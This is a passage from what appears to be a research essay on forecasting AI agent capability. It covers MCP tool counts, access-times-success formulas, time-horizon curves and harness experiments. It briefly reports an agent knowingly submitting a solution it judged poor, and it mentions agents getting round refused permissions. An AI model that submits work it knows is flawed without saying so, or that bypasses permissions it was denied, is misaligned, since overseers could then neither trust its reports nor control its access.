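| Published tools, running total (Stein) | Jan 2025 – Feb 2026 | 4,888 | 177,436 | 2.5 months |
| Server downloads per month (Stein) | Jan 2025 – Feb 2026 | 80,000 | 14 million | 1.7 months |
| GitHub repositories, running total (Chidambaram and colleagues) | Jan – mid-June 2026 | about 16,800 | 33,319 | 5.5 months |
| Servers in the official registry (*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*) | 14 July – 22 Aug 2026 | 16,548 | 24,135 | 2.4 months |
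| SDK downloads per month (Faisal) | Nov 2025 – Nov 2026 | about 90 million | over 700 million | 4.1 months |
| MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users per month (Agentic AI Foundation) | Jan – Aug 2026 | 1 (index) | 98 | 1.1 months |

A forecaster could defend a doubling time of either 5.5 months or 2.5 months as "the growth of agent tools", but the first implies about 4.5-fold growth over a year and the second about 28-fold.

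Part of the spread comes from the starting dates. In January 2025 the protocol was two months old and had almost no tools, so even small additions produced high growth rates. The registry was also small when Stein chose sources in February 2026, at about a tenth the size of Smithery, so some of its later growth probably came from developers listing servers that already existed elsewhere.

Some of the series are running totals, which can't fall and keep rising even when publishing has levelled off. If there are 6,000 repositories and developers add 1,500 a month, the total doubles in four months, then takes eight months to double again, then sixteen. The repository count behaved somewhat like this for most of 2025. Reporting only two endpoints and a doubling time would hide both the flat stretch in monthly additions and the surge that followed, and a forecast from the monthly figures of late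 2025 would have missed the surge.

If monthly downloads in the series had kept doubling every 1.7 months after February 2026, they would have reached about 500 million by November. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* counts 99 million npm and PyPI downloads of packages in the official registry for the 30 days to 5 December. The comparison is rough because the two sources cover different sets of servers, but the fivefold gap is large enough to suggest that download growth slowed.

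Growth in use may not have slowed along with downloads, because agents can use a server hosted on a provider's computers without downloading anything. In the 39 days between the two registry counts, servers available only in hosted form rose from 43% to 50% of the registry, while those that users can only install locally fell from 50% to 44%. The download figures therefore cover a shrinking share of servers. The ChatGPT figures, which don't depend on downloads, more than doubled in August. But they cover only one company's product, and they rise when more people use it as well as when each user connects more tools.

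### Why counts say little about access

To forecast what deployed agents can do, we need the access rate, which is the share of cases of a task in which the agent has all the tools, data and permissions it needs. Even a perfect count of tools would be a poor substitute. The agent that has to move the client meeting in the earlier example gains nothing from a second calendar server if the first one works, or from a thousand new servers for trading cryptocurrency. And if it lacks one permission it needs, it can't move the meeting, however many tools exist.

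Most published tools also seem to get little use. AgentMarketIndex's catalogue listed 78,140 servers on 5 December 2026, but only 24,806 had a readable download count. Ten of those accounted for about 65% of all measured installations. Public data don't show whether anyone uses the 53,334 servers without a readable count.

Public counts miss many of the connections that companies rely on. Uber has more than 10,000 internal services, and according to the Agentic AI Foundation it runs a gateway that automatically turns their endpoints (the addresses at which programs call them) into MCP tools for its own agents. A single company could therefore have as many private tools as a sizeable part of the public registry, and none of them would appear in it. The ready-made connectors in consumer products are easier to see, but their growth is hard to track. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Donating the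 Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation* put the number in Claude's directory at over 75. Faisal reports that more than 10,000 connectors were available for Claude by November 2026. The two figures may not count the same thing, and neither shows how many users have switched a connector on.

Public servers can still be an early sign of such connectors. A developer unconnected with Google published a server for Google Calendar in December 2024. Stein notes that Anthropic added calendar tools to its own products about four months later, and OpenAI did so about eight months later. Most office workers could get access only once these built-in tools were available, and only if their employer allowed it.

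General-purpose tools make the number of published tools an even weaker measure of what agents can access. An agent that can operate a browser can use any website its user can log in to, even if the service has no MCP server. An agent with a command line can write a small program for a task instead of waiting for someone to publish a tool. In Stein's data, general-purpose servers held steady at about 21% of all published servers, while their share of downloads rose from 41% to 50%. If agents end up doing most of their work through browsers and code, the number of specialised tools could level off or fall while the range of systems agents can reach keeps growing.

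## Formulas that combine competence with access

Multiplying a time horizon, which is a length of time, by a number of tools gives a figure that nobody could check. To combine the two trends, a forecaster has to convert each into a probability for the same set of tasks. The trend in tools becomes the chance that an agent has the access it needs, and the trend in models becomes the chance that it succeeds with that access.

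### The product formula

An agent completes one case of a task, such as moving one client's meeting, if it has every tool, piece of data and permission the case requires and then does the work correctly. The chance of both is

P(completed) = P(access) × P(success, given access)

For a whole type of task, these two factors are the access rate, a, and the success rate, p. Each type also gets a weight, w, for how much it matters, and the weights add up to 1. They could reflect numbers of cases, working hours or money. Deployed capability, D, is the sum over all types:

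D = Σ wᵢ × aᵢ × pᵢ

The formula assumes that an agent without access always fails. It also assumes that p is the success rate in the cases where deployed agents have access, whereas a benchmark measures success with access in every case. These two rates can differ widely because a model tends to solve a given task either every time or never. Suppose a model always succeeds on half of a firm's monthly reports and always fails on the other half, so its p on a test is 50%. If the firm gives its agent the data for a random half of the reports, D is 25%. If staff provide the data only for the reports the agent can do, D is 50%.

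Forecasters are more likely to have an average access rate, ā, and an average success rate, p̄, than figures for each type of task. To see what the averages miss, write each aᵢ as ā plus a deviation, do the same for pᵢ, and multiply out. The deviations average to zero, so two of the four terms vanish, which leaves

D = ā × p̄ + Σ wᵢ × (aᵢ − ā) × (pᵢ − p̄)

The last term is the covariance of access and success. It is positive if agents tend to have access to the tasks they do well, and negative if they tend to have access to the tasks they do badly. It is zero if either rate is the same for all types, or if the two rates are uncorrelated. Multiplying the averages gives the right answer only when the covariance is zero.

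For example, an agent might face two equally weighted types of task. It has the access it needs for 90% of tasks of the first type and succeeds at 80% of those. For the second type, the rates are 20% and 60%. D is the average of 0.72 and 0.12, or 0.42. Average access is 0.55 and the average success rate is 0.70. Their product is 0.385, and the difference between D and this product, 0.035, is the covariance of access and success. If the access rates were swapped, the averages would be the same but D would be 0.35.

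The covariance can be much larger. The clerk's agent has access to five of ten tasks, and its model can do eight. Multiplying the averages gives 40%, but the share of tasks the agent can actually do could be anywhere from 30% to 50%.

The correlation between competence and access could be positive or negative. Firms have the most to gain from connecting agents to tools for tasks the agents already do well, and developers have built most public tools for software work, where models are strong. But firms also withhold permission for actions that are simple and risky. Deleting a customer record is no harder for a model than reading one, yet official MCP servers allow deletion less often.

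The formula also shows which improvement would raise D most. In the example, raising access to the second type of task by 30 percentage points would add 9 points to D (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6). Raising the success rate on those tasks by 30 points would add only 3 (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3), because the agent rarely gets to attempt them.

### A published measure of the same form

The nearest published measure is "effective AI coverage", from the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Anthropic defines it as the percentage of a worker's day that Claude can perform successfully. It is the sum of the success rates of the tasks that appear in Claude's usage data, each weighted by its share of the worker's time. Claude itself judges from the transcripts whether a task succeeded.

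The weights change which jobs look most affected. Only two of the nine tasks of data entry workers appear in the usage data, but one of them, entering data from source documents, takes up most of their time and has a high success rate. Their effective coverage is therefore among the highest of any occupation. Weighting lowers the coverage of microbiologists, because half of their tasks appear in the data, but not the laboratory work that takes the most time.

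Success rates matter about as much. AI's estimated contribution to annual productivity growth fell from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points when Anthropic adjusted for AI's failures.

Coverage is a poor substitute for access, however. A task counts as covered when people bring it to Claude, even if they paste in every document by hand and act on the output themselves. A task may also be uncovered simply because nobody has tried it. And if users avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail at, the observed success rate will be higher than the rate over all tasks.

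The data are also from November 2025 and are becoming outdated. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) explains that Claude sessions increasingly consist of long-running agentic tasks and that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI.

### Linking success to the time horizon

The success rate depends on how long a task takes a person, so p needs a separate value for each task length, L. Given a time horizon, H, a simple version of METR's curve supplies it:

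p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6 × log₂(H/L)))

The slope of 0.6 follows from Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. If p is 80% when H/L is 5, the exponent must equal ln 4, or 1.39. Since log₂ 5 is 2.32, the slope is 1.39 / 2.32, or about 0.6. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

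A single slope for all models predicts results better than a separate slope for each, although it is a simplification. METR found this on held-out task families, and Nguyen and Fithian found the same on 11 of their 12 measures of accuracy. With a shared slope and a correction for noisy task lengths, METR's horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 are 7 hours 51 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 30 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope of 0.58 per doubling. The curve fitted to that model alone is shallower, at about 0.41 per doubling.

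The following figures illustrate the formula and are not a forecast. For an agent that starts with a 16-hour horizon and 50% access to tasks of every length, they compare doubling the horizon with raising access to 60%.

| Task length | p at H = 16 hours | p at H = 32 hours | Added to D by doubling H | Added to D by 10 points more access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 95% | 1.8 points | 9.2 points |
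| 4 hours | 77% | 86% | 4.5 points | 7.7 points |
| 16 hours | 50% | 65% | 7.3 points | 5.0 points |
| 100 hours | 17% | 27% | 5.1 points | 1.7 points |

The main limit on D shifts from access to competence as tasks get longer. A perfect model would raise D on one-hour tasks only from 46% to 50%, because the agent lacks the access it needs for the other half. On 100-hour tasks, giving the 16-hour model full access would raise D to only 17%.

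This changes if a firm uses an agent only for tasks on which it succeeds at least 95% of the time. By the formula, those tasks can be at most about a thirtieth as long as the horizon, or 32 minutes for the 16-hour model and 64 minutes for the 32-hour one. Doubling the horizon would then let the firm use the agent for one-hour tasks, although the success rate on them rises by less than four percentage points. These estimates rely on the curve at a success rate for which Kwa and colleagues say they can't measure horizons confidently.

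The choice of curve matters most for long tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) traces one dispute about the curve's shape. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord observed that METR's data fit a constant chance of failure for each minute of human working time. An agent then has a half-life H, and its chance of completing a task of length L is p = 2^(−L/H). Later fits used a Weibull curve, p = 2^(−(L/H)^κ), with κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. A κ below 1 means that the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on, and by 2026 Ord had accepted that the risk probably does fall.

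*Within-task hazards* objects that such data can't show that individual tasks get safer as the agent works on them. If some tasks carry a high constant risk of failure and others a low one, the risky ones fail early and the safer ones remain, so the average risk falls even though the risk within each task stays the same.

| Curve | 1-hour tasks, H from 16 to 32 hours | 100-hour tasks, H from 16 to 32 hours |
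|---|---|---|
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 92% to 95% | 17% to 27% |
| Logistic, slope 0.41 | 84% to 89% | 25% to 34% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 88% to 92% | 12% to 25% |
| Constant half-life | 96% to 98% | 1% to 11% |

Doubling the horizon adds more percentage points to success on the long tasks under every curve, but the starting level varies widely between curves. If the horizon H is wrong by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considers possible, success on 100-hour tasks under the 0.6 formula could be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

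Leading models also now have longer horizons than the one used in this example. Faisal reports a horizon of about a working week. If that is taken as 40 hours, the formula gives success rates of 96% on one-hour tasks and 31% on 100-hour tasks.

Outside METR's tests, success may depend much less on task length. In Anthropic's data on requests that developers' own programs send to Claude, the success rate falls from about 60% on tasks under an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more, a slope of only about 0.2 per doubling. The slope may be shallow partly because users choose which long tasks to try. Nguyen and Fithian also cite work by Mertens and colleagues in which the time a task takes humans only weakly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. For such tasks, a forecaster would do better to measure p for each type of task than to infer it from a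 horizon.

### When a task needs several systems

The product formula treats access as one number, but many tasks need several connections at once. Moving the client meeting takes four: one to look up the client, one to read the calendars, one to change an entry and one to send the email. When access to each system is independent of the rest, the access rate for the task is the product of the separate rates:

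a = a₁ × a₂ × a₃ × a₄

At 60% access to each system, the agent has everything it needs in only 13% of cases (0.6⁴). At 80%, it does in 41%.

Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory applies the same idea to economic production. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the model, output depends on the quality of work at each step, multiplied together, so one bad step spoils the value of all the others.

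In this bottleneck form, each connection adds more when the others are already in place. If access to each of the four systems is 60%, raising one to 80% increases the task's access rate by 4 points, from 13% to 17%. If the other three are already at 80%, the same change adds 10 points, from 31% to 41%. A firm could therefore spend a year connecting systems and see little improvement, then see rapid improvement from the last few connections.

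Independence is a strong assumption, because companies often grant permissions in bundles. If the same 60% of cases had access to all four systems, the task's access rate would be 60%. If every case lacked access to at least one system, it would be zero. With 80% access to each system, the task's rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Survey questions about each system separately can't distinguish these situations, so a survey would also need questions about combinations of systems.

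A common model of competence uses the same multiplication. If an agent fails each step independently with probability ε, it completes T steps with probability (1 − ε)^T. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared this rule with 23,392 runs by ten models on tasks in four groups, from short to very long. Some weaker models did worse than the rule predicts. For example, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which implies 33% on tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2% of those.

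*Beyond pass@1* concludes that reliability decays faster than the independence rule predicts, but its averages don't support this as a general law. Mean success across the ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, whereas the rule predicts 34% (76.3% to the fourth power). Applying the rule to each model separately and then averaging would give a somewhat higher prediction. Three of the strongest models still succeeded on at least 79% of the very long tasks.

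Steps aren't independent, partly because an agent can notice a mistake and correct it. In the failed runs that Kwa and colleagues examined, an early version of GPT-4 kept repeating failed actions in 12 of 31, while OpenAI's later o1 did so in 2 of 32. But when an agent lacks a permission, trying again doesn't help unless someone grants it. Multiplication therefore suits access better than it suits the steps of an agent's work.

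### Tools as extra training

Some tools improve a model at tasks it could already attempt. A model can often multiply two long numbers without a calculator, only less reliably. In 2023, before most current agents existed, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such improvements: training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. They define the compute-equivalent gain of a tool or technique in four steps:

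1. Measure the performance of a model, trained with compute C, without the tool.
2. Measure its performance with the tool.
3. Estimate the compute, C′, that a model without the tool would need to reach that higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means the tool helps as much as training with five times the compute. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and could usually derive only a lower bound from published results. If a small model with a tool beats a large model without it, the gain is at least the ratio of their training compute.

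Besides tools, the paper covered prompts, harnesses, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning (a short extra round of training). Most of the gains were above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

The gains from tools varied greatly by task. Toolformer was a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and a question-answering system. It beat GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much compute, on benchmarks of facts, mathematics and dates. It gained almost nothing on translation, even though it could use a translator. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could use a web browser, had a gain of about 13 on a question-answering test.

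As a forecasting formula, this makes success a function of a single quantity, the training compute multiplied by the gain, G:

p = f(C × G)

If training compute grew fourfold every year, a tool with a gain of 5 would equal about 14 months of progress. Davidson and colleagues suggested tracking the largest gains over time, which would measure progress in tools and training on the same scale.

The formula implies that enough training can always make up for a missing tool. That is plausible for a calculator, but no amount of training would let a model edit a calendar it can't reach. Davidson and colleagues say that the measure has no meaning where a model without the tool can't do the task at all, and they give no figure for many agent harnesses for that reason.

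The measure is unreliable even where it applies. A high gain may only show that extra training does little for a particular test. Assuming a straight-line relation between performance and the logarithm of compute, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.2 million from cleaner data plus majority voting on a mathematics benchmark. They describe some of these estimates as implausibly high. A gain can also change with the size of the model. For instance, small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools at all. Davidson and colleagues also suspected that several techniques together achieve much less than the product of their separate gains, but had too little data to check.

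### When a model can make the missing tool

An agent without the right tool sometimes finds or writes one, as with the reachable capabilities that Sharkey and colleagues describe. Davidson and colleagues discuss an early example, Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the computer game Minecraft. Voyager wrote a program for each new action, saved it in a library and built more complex actions from simpler ones. Its set of tools therefore grew without anyone adding to it.

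Let r be the chance that an agent without access can find or build a substitute. If the substitute works as well as the original tool, the formula for one type of task becomes

D = p × (a + (1 − a) × r)

With a at 50%, p at 80% and r at zero, D is 40%. If r rises to 30%, D becomes 52%. A better model can raise both p and r, so progress in models increases effective access even if no company connects anything new.

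Whether r can approach 1 depends on why the agent lacks access. If there is no ready-made tool for a service, a competent agent with a command line may be able to write one. If an administrator has refused it a password, better programming gives it no legitimate way in. Suppose an agent lacks access in 50% of cases, 20 points because nobody has built the tool and 30 points because nobody has granted permission. A model that could write any tool would raise effective access from 50% to 70%, and the rest would still depend on people. (An agent that got round the refusal would be a security problem, and a forecast should count those cases separately.)

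### Where the predictions differ

The formulas give different predictions for what happens when a strong model loses a tool. Suppose a weak model succeeds at a task 40% of the time with the right tool, and a strong one 80%. The table gives illustrative success rates for the same models without the tool. For the compute-equivalent row, the strong model has 25 times the training compute of the weak one, the tool has a compute-equivalent gain of 5, and the log-odds of success rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. For the substitution row, r is 10% for the weak model and 70% for the strong one.

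| Form | Weak model without the tool | Strong model without the tool | Gain from the tool, weak model | Gain from the tool, strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0% | 0% | 40 points | 80 points |
| Compute-equivalent | 21% | 62% | 19 points | 18 points |
| Substitution | 4% | 56% | 36 points | 24 points |

A tool becomes more valuable as models improve under the product formula, but it can become less valuable under substitution, because strong models can increasingly do without it. The compute-equivalent formula is the only one in which a strong model without the tool beats a weak model with it on every task, provided the difference in compute exceeds the tool's gain. Under substitution, the strong model can win only if it can replace the tool.

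The bottleneck form gives the same figures as the product formula when the tool is either present or absent. But when a task needs four connections and someone adds them one by one, the bottleneck form predicts no gain from the first three and the whole gain from the fourth. Experiments that vary the model and its tools separately can test all these predictions.

Each form probably fits some tools. A calculator behaves like extra training, an agent can replace a missing file converter, and permission to send email is a strict requirement. The product formula is the best starting point for work inside companies, because the access rate and the success rate can be measured separately. If a task needs several systems, a forecaster can calculate the access rate *a* from all of them, and can add *r* where agents are free to write or install software.

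### Why the growth has to slow

Time horizons and tool counts have no upper limit, but access and success rates can't exceed 100%. A forecaster who overlooks this might reason that published tools double every 2.5 months and time horizons every 3.6, so their product doubles every 1.5 months. At that rate, a forecast of deployed capability that starts at 5% would pass 100% in under seven months.

When the horizon grows exponentially, the success rate follows an S-shaped curve. With a slope of 0.6, each doubling of the horizon H adds 0.6 to the log-odds of success, whatever the task's length. Raising the success rate on 100-hour tasks from 17% to 83% would take 5.3 doublings, or 19 months at the latest reported growth rate. Another 5.3 doublings would raise it only to 99%.

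No formula of this kind links the number of tools to the access rate, but the access rate also can't exceed 100%. The number of published tools rose 36-fold in 13 months, and access to a task can't have risen that much unless it began below 3%. If the access rate, a, follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, its proportional growth rate is k × (1 − a), where k is the growth rate when access is near zero. The growth rate is therefore 0.9k at 10% access and 0.1k at 90%.

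While a and p are both small, their growth rates add, so D can grow faster than either. Once one nears its limit, further growth in D depends on the other. For one-hour tasks, the formula already gives a success rate above 90% at a 16-hour horizon, so D can grow hardly any faster than access, however quickly the horizon doubles.

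## Experiments that vary the model and its surroundings separately

The product and substitution formulas make opposite predictions about whether a tool helps a strong model or a weak one more. To test these predictions, researchers have to run every model in every setting. Several research groups ran such experiments in 2026, but nearly all varied the harness and kept the agent's access to outside systems the same.

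### Splitting scores into four parts

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five models in each of five harnesses and split the variation in their scores into four parts. They write the average score of model m in harness h on repetition s as

y(m, h, s) = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m, h) + ε(m, h, s)

Here μ is the average of all the scores. The model effect, α, is how far a model's average lies above or below μ, and the harness effect, β, is the same for a harness. The interaction effect, γ, is the part of a score explained by the pairing of model and harness but not by either alone. ε is the difference between the score from one repetition and the pair's average. To find a part's share of the variation, Wang and colleagues square its values, add them up over all runs and divide by the total variation. The four shares add up to 100% because every model runs in every harness equally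 often.

For example, suppose two models get these scores in two harnesses, with no random variation:

| | Poor harness | Good harness |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20% | 40% |
| Strong model | 40% | 80% |

The good harness doubles both models' scores, as a product formula would predict. The strong model and the good harness each average 60%, 15 points above the overall average of 45%. Adding both 15-point effects to the overall average gives 75% for the strong model in the good harness. Its actual score is 80%, so the interaction effect is 5 points. The model and the harness each account for 47% of the variation in scores, and the interaction accounts for 5%. A small interaction share is therefore no evidence against a product formula, so a forecaster needs to see the individual scores.

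Wang and colleagues tested open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with 26 to 120 billion parameters, in harnesses that included Claude Code and Codex. All the models ran on the same serving software, with a one-hour limit per task. The 107 medical tasks were of four kinds: calculating clinical scores from a patient's record, finding a fact in a history too long for the model to read at once, processing clinical data, and working through hospital websites. With three repetitions, there were 8,025 runs in total.

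On average across the four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, the interaction for 12% and differences between repetitions for 18%. The shares varied a lot by task. In searches through long histories, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40%. In data processing, where agents rarely succeeded, differences between repetitions accounted for 40%, slightly more than the model's 36%.

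Much of the harness's effect came from whether the agent answered at all. An agent's score is the share of questions it answered multiplied by the accuracy of those answers. On the calculations and the history searches, the same model's answer rate differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On questions that a model answered in all five harnesses, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

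### Why estimates of the harness effect disagree

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, found that the model matters far more than the harness. They tested eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. Each model ran in a shared harness, Terminus-2, and in its developer's own, such as Codex for OpenAI's models. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found that model effects had a range of 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, while harness effects had a range of 0.087.

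Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, found the opposite. They ran three models in three harnesses, twice each, on 100 software repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The models solved these percentages:

| | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
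| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

By the method of Wang and colleagues, the harness accounts for 88% of the variation in these nine averages and the model accounts for 3%. The other 9% is a mixture of chance and interaction between the harness and the model.

The choice of models and harnesses explains most of the disagreement. Shi and colleagues included models as far apart as GPT-5-nano and Claude Opus 4.6, and ran them in harnesses that were all in serious use. Zhang and colleagues chose three models with nearly equal results on a coding leaderboard. Their minimal harness didn't retry failed tool calls or shorten long histories, while their full one did both, checked the model's work, and could return to an earlier state. The medical data show how sensitive such comparisons are to the choice of models. In the history searches, changing the model moved scores more than changing the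 harness did when Wang and colleagues counted all five models, but less when they counted only three.

The wide range of models in Harbor-Index is the better guide for a forecast several years ahead, since models are likely to change a great deal over that time. The comparison of nearly equal models is more relevant to a company choosing between current leading models.

The largest gaps between harnesses appear when one of them suits the task badly. *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, lists results on 50 software repair tasks. Two models had gaps of 34 points: Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. OpenAI's o4-mini had gaps of 48 points, but Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning effort had a gap of only 8. Most of these figures come from a single run, but 34 points is 17 of the 50 tasks, which is too many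 to attribute to chance.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that SWE-Agent, a harness with its own interface for editing code, scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons than a general-purpose harness that the leaderboard's team uses for several benchmarks. On a benchmark of reproducing published research, a harness specialised for that task scored higher than the general-purpose one in 9 of 12. But specialised harnesses can fall behind. *CORE-Bench is solved*, a later post about the same benchmark, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored far higher in Claude Code than in the specialised harness, though part of the difference came from the team correcting grading errors.

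In February 2026, METR compared competent harnesses and found no significant difference in time horizon. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It tested GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, in which copies of the model advise, propose several actions and rate them before the harness carries out the best one. METR then recalculated the horizons on many random redraws of its data (bootstrapping). Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%.

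METR concludes from these figures only that the choice of harness doesn't make a huge difference for these models. A moderate difference could easily go unnoticed because each time horizon is so uncertain. METR also points out that people usually check on Claude Code and Codex as they work, whereas its tests have no human partner. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering more help, even though there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed its four-step plan to the end, realised that the solution was poor and submitted it anyway.

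Leaderboard data on GPT-5 look quite different. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that the model scored 33.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, in the Mini-SWE-Agent harness and 49.6% in Codex. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier, that gap is equivalent to slightly more than one doubling of the time horizon. The result may differ because Codex was compared here with a weaker harness than Triframe, which weighs several possible actions at each step. The entries also come from separate submissions, which may differ in other ways.

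A larger budget of tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, explains little of this. METR allowed Opus 4.5 eight million tokens per task, and raising the limit to 32 million in Claude Code barely changed the horizon. On the software repair leaderboard, o3 scored 46% in a harness that cost $483 to run and zero in one that cost $586. How a harness handles a full context can matter much more. Wang and colleagues built a harness with parts they could switch off, and limited each request to about 65,000 tokens. When they switched off the summarising of old messages, the success rate of one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on hospital websites fell from 44% to about 5%.

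The effect of the harness also depends on the type of task. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four harnesses with up to four models on six benchmarks. On a test of planning with very long contexts, MiniMax M3 scored 87% in the Codex harness and 13% in the Pi harness. On software repair, the same model scored 31% in Codex and 63% in OpenCode. In simulated customer service, it scored between 45% and 51% in all four harnesses.

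Zhang and colleagues gave every harness the same tool permissions and resource limits in these tests, so differences in access can't explain the gaps. But the harnesses presented the tools differently, which can greatly affect a model's performance.

### When a different harness reverses a ranking

A model that does better than another in one setting can do worse in a different one, though forecasters usually assume otherwise. *When Agents Fail* includes an example from 45 software repair tasks, with four attempts at each. DeepSeek V4 Flash beat MiniMax M3 by 36% to 31% in Codex, but MiniMax won by 63% to 32% in OpenCode.

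Other reported reversals are less convincing. In the three-by-three table above, the order of two models changes in six of nine possible comparisons, but three of those changes depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one run out of 200. Models this close will often change places by chance, even if the harness affects them all equally.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well model rankings carry over between harnesses on nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and 13 from Harbor-Index. Their measure is near 1 when the models rank in the same order under two harnesses and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 across benchmarks. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings, which is also scored from 0 to 1, by no more than about 0.1, because the uncertainty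 comes from having tested so few harnesses.

The same benchmarks ranked specific pairs of model and harness with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. Deployed agents are such pairs, so current tests are better at comparing products than at isolating a model's contribution.

Weaker models tend to depend more on their harness. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, such as updating records and preparing reports. For nine of the models, the best and worst harnesses were 5 to 9.5 points apart. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65 in OpenCode and 26 in Goose. Models' average scores correlated at −0.76 with the spread of their scores across harnesses, or −0.67 without Qwen.

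This pattern resembles the substitution formula, in which a strong model can do for itself what its surroundings fail to provide. There are exceptions even among the strongest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which did far better on ARC-AGI-3 in the harness that preserved its hidden reasoning. A strong model can retry a failed command, but it may be unable to recover information that its harness has discarded.

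How much the harness matters also depends on how success is measured. Harness-Bench gives partial credit for each completed part of a task. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, and that score varied little between harnesses, but the share of tasks it completed in full varied by 9 points. For GLM-5.3, this share varied by 13.5 points. The choice of harness therefore matters more to a company that needs finished work than average scores suggest.

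A harness can also handle so much of a task that the choice of model barely affects the score. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a test in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable service. The original harness retried failed requests, fetched every page and removed duplicates. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The researchers then left these steps to the models and checked the submitted records against the correct ones. Eight models then scored from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. Both changes were necessary, because the original scoring program gave invented records as much credit as real ones.

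### What the harness experiments leave out

In most of these experiments, the agent can reach every system its task requires. Wang and colleagues' website tasks, for instance, start with a browser session that covers the patient records, the insurer's portal and the fax portal. The access rate is therefore 100% for every model and harness, so the experiment measures only the success rate given access.

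The harness's 12% share of the variation therefore does not measure how much success depends on access. If a hospital took away the fax portal, every model would fail the tasks that end with a fax, unless it had another way to send one. The shares would then depend mainly on how many such tasks the test contained. Access could be the main limit on deployed agents even if the harness's share were zero.

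The sandbox experiment by Cheng and colleagues comes closer to a test of access, because it tested the same models with and without a computer. In mathematics, the sandbox improved GPT-5's results but worsened a small model's. The product formula correctly predicts that the stronger model gains more, but it doesn't allow for a tool that worsens a model's results. The experiment didn't test the effect of permission to use a company's systems.

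Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a leaderboard on which a smaller change, adding a helper agent for searching code, raised several models' scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points. The six leading models on that leaderboard scored between 41% and 46% in a standard harness. Those scores are so close that a product formula and a fixed bonus for every model predict almost the same gains, so the result doesn't favor either formula.

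### Adding, removing and hiding tools

Taking tools away sometimes helps. Zhang, Xu and colleagues list a case from the software company Vercel, which cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2, after which its success rate rose from 80% to 100%. Their table doesn't give the number of test questions, and if there were only five, one more success would produce the same rise. The agent may also have kept most of its access, since two general tools, such as a command line and a database query, can replace many specialised ones.

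Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes how tools that work well separately can interfere with each other. An agent that handles software projects on GitHub might have access to the website, a command line and GitHub's MCP server, and it has to choose between them at every step. If it switches to another version of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old one. Permission to use the MCP server also doesn't log the agent in to the website.

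Microsoft also inspected 1,470 working MCP servers. Most had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256. OpenAI advises developers to aim for fewer than 20 at a time. A tool named "search" appeared on 32 servers. One tool returned an average of 557,766 tokens per call, more than GPT-5 can process at once. The survey shows that the conditions for interference are common, but it didn't measure how often they make a task fail.

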